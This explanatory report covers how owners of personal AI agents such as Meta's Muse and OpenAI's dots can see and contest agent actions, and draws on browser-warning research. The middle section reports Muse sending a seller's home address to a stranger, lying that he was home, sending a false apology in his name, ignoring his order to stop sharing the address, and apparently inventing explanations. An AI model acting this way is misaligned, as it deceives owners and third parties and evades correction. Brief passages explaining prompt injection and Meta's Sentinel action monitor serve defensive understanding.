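# How owners of household and personal AI agents can see, understand and contest what the agents do

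## Personal agents and what their owners need to see

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person or household through their accounts, payments or devices. It can reorder groceries, answer an email, move a dentist's appointment or turn down the heating. The owner is the person the agent acts for, typically someone without the technical training to read code or a computer log.

Personal AI agents reached millions of people in the autumn of 2026, and their misunderstandings can do more harm than a chatbot's. A person can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) points out that an assistant that misunderstands an instruction could spend money, send an email or cancel a booking before its owner realizes anything is wrong. The question of how laypeople can keep track of such systems is only partly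 new. Browser makers, banks and thermostat companies have long sent warnings and reports to non-experts, and researchers have measured how those people respond.

### How a personal agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text. Because the model can only write, developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with other software. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes the loop for agents that operate ordinary websites and apps. A model that can interpret images reads the current state of the screen. The language model then generates the next command based on the owner's goal, and a controller carries it out by imitating a person's clicks and typing. The screen changes and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck. Filling a basket with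 thirty groceries can easily take a hundred turns of the loop.

An agent's tools are the programs that the model can call on, such as a browser, a calendar or a payment service. Accounts extend what those tools can do. An agent with the owner's supermarket login, for example, can do whatever the owner could do on that site. Memory is text stored from earlier sessions that the software gives the model again, so that nobody has to repeat each week that the household eats no pork. Agents also need a trigger to start work when nobody is typing. Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product for office tasks, can run once, repeat at set times, start when some event occurs or watch for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Many agents run on a computer in the company's data center and keep working when the owner's phone is off,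 so the owner doesn't see most of their actions as they happen and learns of them later or not at all.

### The products in use in late 2026

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for people 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). The owner talks to it in a thread similar to text messages. Muse works on its own virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on Meta's servers, and the owner can watch its browser, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

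Six weeks after the launch, Mark Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse. About 25% of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with it, and their average purchase was over $200. Internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* shows that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, while more than 4 million used it in some way. Roughly a million people therefore used the agent in a given week without telling it to do anything. Some of the three quarters or so who don't use their Muse on a typical day have surely given up on it, but a task that an owner set up earlier can keep running on days when the owner does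 not look.

OpenAI's equivalent is the dot, which it announced at its developer conference on September 29, according to CBS News's *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own cloud computer. Owners can reach it by text message or in ChatGPT, and can connect it to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Dots first came with expensive plans, but on December 2 OpenAI extended them to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide, including in Europe. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes household uses such as catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill, or noticing that the price of a recently bought television has dropped by $300 and starting a refund request once the owner approves. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to a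 company figure in Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026), but that number includes business seats and is a poor guide to how many people have set up a dot. Anthropic released a competitor, Claude Duet, as a research preview on October 21, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026).

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that people install on their own computers, so owners have to set up many of the safeguards that Meta or OpenAI would otherwise provide. Even specialists get this wrong. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Home assistants such as Amazon's Alexa are older than any of these agents. They began in the 2010s as voice-controlled speakers and now control lights, locks and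 heating. Amazon and Google have rebuilt theirs around large language models.

### Noticing, understanding and contesting

A hypothetical grocery order shows what an owner needs from any of these products. A woman asks her agent to order groceries from one supermarket every Thursday evening, for delivery on Friday, and to spend no more than $150. One Thursday her usual coffee is out of stock, so the agent chooses a larger bag of another brand, which brings the groceries to $147. The supermarket adds a $7 delivery fee and charges her card $154. She meant the limit to cover everything, but the agent applied it only to the groceries. No malfunction or theft is involved.

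The owner has to notice the action while knowing about it can still help her. An emailed receipt doesn't help if the agent also sorts her inbox and files receipts away. In the starkest failure of this kind so far, Muse sold a keyboard without its owner's knowledge.

Understanding means she can tell what the agent did, what it cost her and whether it matches what she asked for. She does not need to know how a language model works. A message such as "Order placed, 1 substitution applied" would alert her to the order but leave out the two things she cares about, the coffee and the extra $4.

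To contest the action, she needs a way to stop, reverse or correct it, or to take it to someone who has to respond. If the supermarket stops accepting changes at midnight and she reads a clear message about the order at breakfast, she will understand what happened, but too late to change the coffee order.

An agent's action is legible when the agent's owner can see, understand and contest it. Legibility depends on both the owner and the action, so the same screen may make a purchase legible to one member of a household but not to another.

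### Where the owner can step in

The grocery order offers seven points at which the software can inform the owner or she can intervene.

| Point | When it comes in the grocery errand | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Permission at setup | Once, when she connects the supermarket account and her card | Every future order |
| Approval before an action | Thursday evening, with the basket full and unpaid | This order, at no cost |
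| Live view | While the agent fills the basket | This order, if she happens to be watching |
| Alert | Just after payment, or when something unusual happens | This order, until the supermarket's cut-off |
| Activity feed | Whenever she opens the app | Next week's order, and perhaps this one |
| Explanation on request | When she asks why the coffee is different | Her instructions to the agent |
| Undo or dispute | After payment or delivery | The money, and sometimes the goods |

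At setup the owner will probably give a standing permission, one approval that covers all later actions of a kind, such as "Allow Always". This saves more effort than anything else on the list, but she grants it when she knows least about how the agent will use it. Narrower permissions reduce the risk. Axios reports that Muse's owners can separate permission to read from permission to make changes, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) presents the Custom Rules feature in dots as a way for owners to set their preferences. The most restrictive choice is to withhold access altogether. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love the help but does not trust any commercial agent with his email or banking details.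 That protects him but rules out most of what the agent could do.

An approval prompt asks the owner to allow or refuse an action before it happens. Dots that shop for their owners send one for every purchase, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). At Meta, a separate system called Sentinel checks each action that Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the owner. Meta's executives told Axios they ask selectively because people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, and experiments on browser security warnings measured it well before consumer agents existed. A prompt that read "Pay $154, including $7 delivery?" would have settled the matter of the grocery order in seconds, but it is less clear that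 the owner would still read such a prompt by the fortieth weekly order.

Watching the agent live gives her the most detail but uses up the time she hoped to save. Software can keep the same detail for later as an action trace, a step-by-step record of a task with screenshots, tool calls (commands the agent sent to other programs) and the agent's comments. An activity feed is a much shorter, plain-language list of what the agent has done. The profile page of a dot is similar to an activity feed. Keverenge writes that it shows what the dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and that the owner can remove tasks there. A feed's designer has to choose what to leave out. For example, the entry "Ordered groceries, $154" is accurate but omits the coffee.

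Alerts interrupt the owner, so they have to be rare enough to keep her attention. A false alarm is an alert about an action that was harmless and wanted. The share of alerts that are false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful or unwanted. Suppose that her agent takes 1,000 actions a month and she would object to 2 of them, a base rate of 0.2%. A fairly good detector that catches both, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998, will send her about 12 alerts, of which 10 are false alarms.

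If she asks the agent why it bought the other coffee, the answer is a self-report, meaning the agent's own account of what it did and why, rather than a record made by other software. The model generates this answer the same way it generates all its other text, so a fluent reason may not be the real one. She can check the price the agent gives against the supermarket's receipt and her card statement, which the agent didn't write, but she can't use them to check its reasons. An owner who never checks risks overreliance, which means accepting an agent's wrong result as right.

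Whether an owner can undo an action depends on other people's rules as much as on the agent. A supermarket sets the cut-off for changing an order and decides whether to take back an unopened bag of coffee, and the card company decides what counts as a valid dispute. An owner who gave the agent standing permission to make purchases is in a weaker position to dispute a charge than one whose card number was stolen. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that somebody has already read.

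### Why a developer's log does not serve the owner

Companies that build agents already keep detailed records of what the software does, but letting owners see them would not be enough. For the grocery order, such a log would contain every page the browser loaded, every command, every error and retry, and the text the model produced. A developer reads it to find out where a program failed, whereas the owner wants to know whether she got what she asked for at the price she had in mind. The $7 fee would appear on one line among hundreds, and nothing would mark it as important, because the agent understood the instruction in a way that kept the order within the limit.

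There is evidence that ordinary users struggle with material that is much easier to use than this. Shome and colleagues reviewed how companies market AI agents. They collected 102 products from online directories and web searches, left out those meant for specialists, and sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software for the user, creating documents and other content, and providing analysis or recommendations. They then asked 31 people to attempt representative tasks from each group with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants thought aloud as they worked, a standard usability research method for finding where people become confused, and the researchers also interviewed them.

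The tasks were simple by design, and most participants completed them and were impressed. They still ran into five barriers. The agents' abilities did not match people's expectations. The agents presumed trust they had not earned. They did not adapt to the different ways people like to work with a helper. They overwhelmed users with communication. And they lacked what the researchers call meta-cognitive abilities, roughly an awareness of what they can and cannot do, which a good collaborator needs.

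The problem of excessive communication is most relevant to logs. The participants read output that companies had written for consumers, about short tasks, while the agent worked in front of them. A log of a week's unattended work is longer and harder to read. Agents that presume their users' trust are also a problem, because an owner can hardly judge a result if the agent gives her no reason to believe it.

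The study is a limited guide to the agents of late 2026. Thirty-one people thinking aloud can show what kinds of trouble arise, but not how common each kind is. The products have also changed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent to handle tasks as AI apps evolve* (2025) reported that OpenAI folded Operator's features into a newer agent in July 2025, and OpenAI now labels its announcement of that agent, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated. The gap between what people expect and what agents can do has probably changed a good deal since then. The problem of communication volume is less likely to have eased, because an agent that works for days has more to report than one that works for ten minutes. The participants also sat at a screen and attended to the agent throughout, so the study is mainly about understanding and offers little evidence about whether people notice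 what an agent does while they are busy with something else.

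## Meta's Muse and the keyboard sale its owner did not know about

In late September 2026, Meta's Muse agreed to sell a computer keyboard for Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto. It gave the buyer Robb's home address and told the buyer that Robb was at home when he was not. Robb says he knew nothing about the sale until the buyer had come to his building. He had seen Muse's plush-toy-like avatar on Instagram and wanted to find out whether the agent could spare him some haggling, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026).

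The basic facts are fairly solid because they don't depend on Robb alone. The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and spoke to the buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's September 28 report. The summary puts Muse's launch two weeks too late, so its small details may be unreliable, but other outlets describe the same sequence of events.

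### What happened

Robb listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand sales, and put Muse in charge of the replies. According to a message Muse later sent him, he entered his address as the pickup location on Thursday, September 24, and separately approved automatic replies.

That Saturday, a buyer asked whether the keyboard was still available and immediately got the reply "Yep still available!" The buyer and Muse agreed on a price, which Robb later called a lowball, and Muse sent the address. Several hours later, the buyer arrived at Robb's apartment building with his wife and daughter.

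In *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) lists the times shown in a screenshot that Robb posted. The buyer reached the building at around 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. About an hour later he received an apology, also from Robb's account, which said that Robb had "got tied up" and missed him. This was also untrue, since Robb had not known anyone was coming.

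Accounts differ slightly on how Robb found out. Constantin reports that Muse told him late that night, while Sataua writes only that he found out within a day of putting the agent to work. Robb first messaged the buyer himself 24 hours later, explaining that Muse had taken over his Marketplace account and given out his address. The two men eventually made amends.

### How Sentinel checks an action

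Meta had designed Muse on the assumption that it would sometimes go wrong. The company's staff had used it on their own inboxes and calendars since early 2026, and this "didn't always work out as planned", according to Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that each owner's virtual machine has two separate compartments, one for the agent, its tools and the owner's files, and another for the security software and more sensitive data. Muse can log in to a service without seeing the password, and taking full control of the agent's compartment does not give a program control of the other.

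Sentinel runs outside the agent's compartment. It allows each proposed action, blocks it or asks the owner. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and Sheasha writes that the agent can't override Sentinel. Meta also promised that Muse would check with people before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. An owner might expect Muse to check before replying to a stranger on Marketplace too, because that is similar to sending an email.

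Much of this design protects owners from attackers. In an attack called prompt injection, web pages or incoming messages contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Meta pays outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects one user. But there is no sign that anyone attacked Robb's Muse. The buyer asked ordinary questions, and the barriers between the compartments may have worked as intended. Sentinel could also have asked Robb before each message went out, but he had already given an answer that covered them all.

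### What "Allow Always" covered

When Robb asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered him two options, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he chose "Allow Always". This let Muse answer all his Marketplace messages from then on with the information he had provided, including his address. Robb described this choice after speaking with David Singleton, whom SiliconANGLE identifies as Meta Superintelligence Labs' vice president of engineering for consumer products.

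Robb had understood it more narrowly. He wrote on Threads that he thought Muse would still ask him to approve offers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* adds that he expected to give another approval before anyone visited.

This misunderstanding is enough to explain how the sale got past Sentinel, though that is an inference, because none of the coverage includes Sentinel's decisions from that day. Muse would have submitted a series of requests to send a Marketplace reply, and Robb had approved Marketplace replies without any limit. Each request would have matched that permission, so Sentinel would have had no reason to interrupt him. But the replies had very different consequences for him.

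| What the reply did | Consequence for Robb | What could still have put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed that the keyboard was available | None that he would mind | Nothing to correct |
| Accepted the price | Less money than he wanted | Backing out before the pickup |
| Gave the address | A stranger knew where he lived | Nothing |
| Confirmed that he was there | A family kept waiting outside | A correction before 9:38 pm |
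| Apologized for being busy | A false excuse in his name | Telling the buyer the truth, as he did a day later |

Choosing "Allow One Time" instead would probably have meant about five prompts for this buyer alone, enough that the owner might start approving them out of habit. It would also have defeated much of the purpose of the product. *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (Kantra, 2026) sums up Meta's pitch as an agent that can negotiate, fill out forms and pay for things without constant supervision.

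Robb needed a permission that let Muse answer questions but made it ask before accepting a price or giving out the address. The access settings that Meta described at the launch would not obviously have provided this. They let owners choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, for example whether it can only read their email or also send it. Muse needed permission to send messages in order to answer the buyer at all, and it sent the harmless reply in the same way as the harmful ones. Robb's idea of what he had approved depended on what a message would commit him to, which settings of this kind don't take into account.

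Meta has a reasonable argument about the address. A buyer needs to know the pickup location, and private sellers commonly send theirs once they have agreed on a sale. But a seller who sends it himself chooses when to do so and has some idea of who is asking. Robb had supplied the address in one step and approved replies in another. Muse combined the two and shared the address, a decision Robb thought he had kept for himself.

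Muse gave Robb much the same explanation. It called sharing the address a mistake and wrote, "I never asked for consent." This fits with what Meta told Robb about the permission, but it is still a self-report. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) concludes that Muse invented its first explanation of how it had read another user's messages, though Meta denies that Muse read them without permission. The messages about the sale and Robb's description of the two options are better evidence than Muse's own explanation.

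### Hours without an alert

The broad permission would have done less harm if Robb had heard about the sale in time. Muse gave out the address several hours before the buyer arrived, so an alert during those hours would have let Robb cancel the visit, go home or suggest meeting somewhere else. He told the Guardian that he received no notice of the sale or the meeting, but on X he wrote that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had already shown up. Some kind of question may have reached him that evening, then, but too late to prevent the visit.

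In its launch announcement, Meta promises owners "a complete audit trail" of everything Muse has done and plans to do. If the trail worked as advertised, Robb could have seen the pickup there for most of the afternoon or evening. He had no particular reason to look, because he mistakenly believed that Muse would ask him before accepting an offer. When no question came, he could assume that nobody had made an acceptable one.

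An alert for every reply would have been nearly as tiresome as a prompt for every reply. But agreements to meet a stranger at the owner's home are rare, even for people who sell a lot of things. They also have a set time, and hardly anyone would resent an alert about one. If the agent had been required to send an alert for every such agreement, Robb would have received one for this meeting even after choosing "Allow Always".

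### The buyer thought he was writing to Robb

The buyer told the Guardian that he believed he was talking to Robb the whole time. This surprised Robb too, because he had assumed that Meta, which owns Marketplace, Messenger and Muse, would mark messages from the agent. Meta AI, the company's chatbot, makes it obvious that it is software. Muse wrote casually, in the first person and from Robb's account, and Robb said it was "almost imitating me".

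Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like handing someone your keys and a to-do list. A person selling a keyboard for a friend would normally say so. The buyer would then have known that the person replying might be wrong about whether Robb was at home, and could have asked to hear from Robb before setting out with his family. With Muse answering the inbox, that request might never have reached Robb. For a label to help, the buyer would also need a way to contact the owner without going through the agent.

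The buyer had approved nothing and could not have known there was a permission to approve. He and his family still spent over 20 minutes outside a building at night, and Robb's account received the bad rating. Muse's permission options involve only the owner, although an agent that negotiates with people outside the household can mislead them as easily as it can mislead the owner.

### The address went out again

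After Robb learned what had happened, he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. He also told it to stop giving out his address, then asked friends to test whether it would comply. He told the Guardian that it gave his address to five people.

This failure is the hardest to excuse. Meta can argue that Robb approved the original replies, but his instruction to stop was unambiguous. The test was informal, and Bot Mutiny does not report how many friends took part or how they asked, so it gives no failure rate. It is also unclear whether Robb had withdrawn the standing permission as well.

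The standing permission matters because Muse's owners have several ways to stop something, and these probably work on different parts of the system. An instruction typed into the chat becomes part of the text the language model reads, and the model can fail to apply it. A change to the access settings should affect what Sentinel lets through, regardless of what the model writes. Owners can also tell Muse to "forget" specific things, such as an address, which it should then be unable to send. Someone who talks to Muse as they would to a friend would naturally tell it to stop, and nothing about the chat would suggest that changing the settings might be more reliable.

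Sharing the address also can't be undone, whereas eligible purchases that Muse makes through the payment service Link come with free returns. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, makes a similar point to Sataua about the information that owners give to agents. Owners can withdraw access later, he said, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. What the buyer and the five friends have seen can't be taken back either. The damage in this case was small, since Robb lives in a building with security and the buyer only wanted a keyboard.

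### Meta's response

Singleton replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Singleton was referring to earlier cases and had not yet finished investigating Robb's. Robb disputed that the description fitted his case.

The disagreement is about what it means to ask correctly. Muse asked Robb for permission once, and he gave it. Meta's description fits most of what happened if asking correctly only requires getting a yes before acting, but not if the owner must also understand what he is agreeing to, because Robb believed he would get to approve each offer. The second standard is the one that matters to an owner, and it is harder for a company to check because its records show which button a person pressed but not what they thought it meant.

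Singleton's finding is also less reassuring than he presumably intended. Muse had been on the market for about three weeks, and Meta had already investigated several similar complaints, though some may date from testing before the launch. If the owners in those cases had all given permission and were still surprised by the result, the software worked as intended but its prompts repeatedly failed to make clear what people were approving. Singleton did not say how many cases there were or give details that would let an outsider judge.

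We can't tell from Robb's experience how often this happens. Muse had more than 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to a Sensor Tower estimate in Columbus (2026), *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*. If one download in 10,000 had led to a similar surprise, there would have been 250 cases, most of them involving people without an audience, and the news coverage could look much the same as if Robb's were the only one. Some owners would also not complain about a disclosure. An owner who was at home when the buyer came to the door would have sold the keyboard and perhaps never wondered how the buyer got the address.

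Robb was not a typical owner either. He told Sataua that he went into it "like a guinea pig", and he may have granted access more freely than someone not looking for material. But he reviews technology professionally and still misread a choice between two buttons. People with less experience seem unlikely to do much better.

Meta has announced a version of Muse in which only the owner holds the key to an encrypted virtual machine. This would keep Meta from reading the owner's data but would not affect what the agent sends to a buyer. Robb says Meta told him it would also make the permission choice clearer, a much smaller change but the one relevant to his case. It is uncertain whether the company has done so. It might be enough to add a line under "Allow Always" stating that Muse will accept offers and share the pickup address without asking again. That would have corrected Robb's misunderstanding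 before the sale began, if he had read it.

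## Browser security warnings and why people stop reading them

An extra line of text under "Allow Always" helps only owners who read it. Browser makers had the same problem in the 2000s, when they began to show people warnings before opening risky websites. Researchers have since recorded how people responded to tens of millions of real warnings.

Browsers give two main kinds of warning. A malware or phishing warning appears when a site is on a list of pages that spread harmful software or trick visitors into giving up their passwords. This list is rarely wrong. A certificate warning, also called an SSL warning after the encryption system involved, appears when the browser can't verify the digital certificate a website uses to prove its identity. These warnings are much less reliable. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate,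 and the browser usually can't distinguish the two. *Improving SSL warnings*, a set of slides by Felt, lists other harmless causes, such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software, or the login page of a public Wi-Fi network.

### Early laboratory studies

*Crying Wolf*, an early study by Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), had 100 people look up information online and showed them certificate warnings along the way. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that 90% of participants using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 ignored the warning and went on to their bank's website. Firefox 3 had a more complicated warning, and 55% got past it. The rates were slightly higher on a university library's website, where people had less to lose.

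However, people may behave differently in a laboratory. When another team repeated the experiment, 46% of its participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier study with 57 participants, 53% ignored a certificate warning at a bank's website, but only 36% did so among those who logged in with their own passwords instead of playing a role.

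### Twenty-five million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using telemetry, the usage data that people agree to send to a browser's developer. They counted 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013, and recorded whether each user left or continued to the site. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue.

| Type of warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
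|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings, which contradicted the common belief among security experts that users ignore them all. The figures come only from people who had agreed to share data. Firefox's certificate figure is based on about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions, compared with almost 17 million for Chrome.

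The large difference between the two certificate warnings has several possible causes. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome one, but this was probably not the main reason. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome's users still continued more often. Part of the difference came from missing data. Chrome completely blocked certain important sites, such as PayPal, when the check failed, so its figures left out people who would have chosen not to continue to those sites. This could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

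Firefox also stored a permanent exception by default when a user chose to proceed to a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site but visits a second one nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and dismisses one, a click-through rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and dismisses nine. Her behavior is the same, but in Chrome she has eight more chances to learn that she can ignore the warning.

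The timing of the clicks suggests that such learning takes place. Chrome's most common certificate error was an unrecognized issuer. People dismissed 81.8% of those warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They dismissed 57.4% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, about half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this difference as fatigue from repetition. They also point out that people may pause at an expired certificate because the site used to work and the warning surprises them.

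Hardly anyone looked for more information. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. Expertise did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, dismissed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users dismissed 8.9%, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

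### Obeying a warning without understanding it

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described how Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. Their preferred goal was comprehension, meaning that users understand where the threat comes from, which data is at risk and how likely a false alarm is. If users didn't understand the warning, the team still wanted them to leave the site, which they called adherence.

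In a survey by Sunshine and colleagues, fewer than half of the respondents could accurately explain a certificate warning. One wrote, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen". That might be a reasonable thought about a virus, but using a Mac doesn't stop someone from intercepting a connection.

The old warning mentioned certificates, security credentials and the computer's operating system. The new one began, "Attackers might be trying to steal your information", and gave passwords, messages and credit cards as examples. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

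Felt and colleagues tested the wording, along with that of three other browsers, using one-question surveys that drew 7,537 responses. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. The correct answer, that a hacker might read the email, was chosen by 37.7% of people who saw the old text and 49.2% of those who saw the new text, which is about the score expected from guessing. The other answer was that the computer might get malware. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on Bank of America's website. Only 18% picked bank statements with either text, and most people chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

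Respondents were better at judging false alarms. They thought an attack was more likely when the warning appeared while they were paying bills than while they were watching movies. They were right, because banks tend to maintain their certificates well, which makes an error on a bank's site more suspicious. But they did about as well with the old warning text as with the new text.

The researchers then showed different versions of the warning to users of pre-release Chrome. With the original text and layout, 30.9% obeyed. Putting the new text into the old layout raised this to only 32.1%. When they also changed the layout, 58.3% obeyed. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because it steers people towards the choice the designer recommends. After Google released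 the new warning to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

So the better explanation contributed almost nothing to the change in behavior. Some users may have left only because they did not find the link. The researchers took this possibility seriously, though they saw no complaints about it. They also could not tell which warnings came from real attacks. The redesign was still a success for a browser, because a person who leaves a dangerous site is protected even if she thinks the problem is a virus.

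### What repetition does to attention

In habituation, the brain forms a model of something the first time a person sees it. It then unconsciously compares later images with that model and gives less attention to those that match. This is usually useful, because nobody could get through a day if they had to examine every familiar object afresh. But people also pay less attention to a warning that looks familiar, even if its message has changed.

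Researchers first inferred habituation from people's behavior, so they couldn't tell whether people had not looked at a warning or had looked and disagreed with it. In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed habituation directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply when people saw the same warnings again. It also fell for pictures of ordinary software, but less. The next year, some of the same researchers found a dramatic drop after only the second viewing, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

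Testing whether attention recovers overnight requires more than one session. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 people who spent half an hour in a scanner on each of five consecutive days. Each day they saw 160 images of warnings mixed with 100 images of other software and rated how serious each warning was, while an eye tracker counted the points where their gaze rested. The average count fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between sessions, but not enough to make up for the decline.

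People don't normally see 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner, and looking less at a picture doesn't necessarily mean making a worse decision. The team's other experiment addressed both objections, and of these studies it is the closest to an agent owner's situation.

### Three weeks of permission requests

Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students that it had nothing to do with the research. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose three apps out of ten, install them on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were not: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling the user's browsing data. The researchers told the students never to install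 an app that asked for any of these, and made them pass a quiz on the four. Students who reviewed too many such apps could lose their course credit.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five requests per weekday on average. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%. Students still knew which permissions were dangerous at the end, rating their concern about the risky ones at about 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with about 2 for the harmless ones.

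Habituation may not explain all of this decline. The apps were safe, so a student who installed one that supposedly deleted photos would have found her photos still there. She might reasonably have concluded that the list exaggerated the danger. But another group of students had the same chance to learn this, and their rejection rate fell only to 76% when they saw warnings that kept changing in appearance. The 21-point difference between the groups is hard to explain by what the students had learned about the apps, and suggests a difference in attention instead.

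The students were young and had to install three apps to finish a daily assignment. An agent's owner would feel similar pressure to approve requests, because refusing one would leave unfinished a task she wanted done. Unlike the students, she would not have first passed a quiz on which requests to refuse, or been told she would be penalized for mistakes.

### Ordinary notifications dull the response to warnings

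Phones show people dozens of messages a day that have nothing to do with security. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether dismissing such messages also makes people careless about a security warning they have not seen before. In the study, 600 people recruited online sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click to continue. A security warning appeared in place of the score after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

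One of the warnings asked for access to the user's location and looked much like the score box. People who had dismissed 14 score boxes had 2.6 times the odds of accepting it compared with those who saw it first, or roughly 46% against 25%. The effect was smaller and less certain for a request to install a browser add-on, which also resembled the score box. There was no clear effect for two warnings that looked different. Participants who instead saw a picture of a yellow duck took about as long to respond to it after 14 score boxes as at the beginning, so tiredness does not seem to explain the result.

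The evidence that looking different protects a warning is weaker than the evidence that looking similar harms it. Very few people accepted one of the two distinctive warnings at either point, and with about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), strengthens the case with two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. It reports that the effect can occur even when people consciously know the difference between a warning and a notification. It also reports that designers can reduce the effect by changing either how a warning looks or how people respond to it.

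### Designs that force attention

The changing warnings in the app store used what researchers call polymorphic design. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, designed a warning of this kind and tested it in two experiments, using fMRI and mouse-cursor tracking. People habituated to it substantially less than to conventional warnings. The versions in the five-day scanner study added a symbol, turned the background red, or made the warning shake or grow. The app store used 16 variations. Changing the appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it, and by the end students who saw the changing versions still accepted about a quarter of the risky apps.

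In 2013 and 2014, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs that are harder to dismiss without looking. They made people answer the same dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately in the 2013 experiment, according to the summary by Vance and colleagues. In 2014, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third. Felt and colleagues report that when Bravo-Lillo's team added small obstacles to installation dialogs, participants made better decisions about what to install, perhaps because they had to spend longer looking at the dialog.

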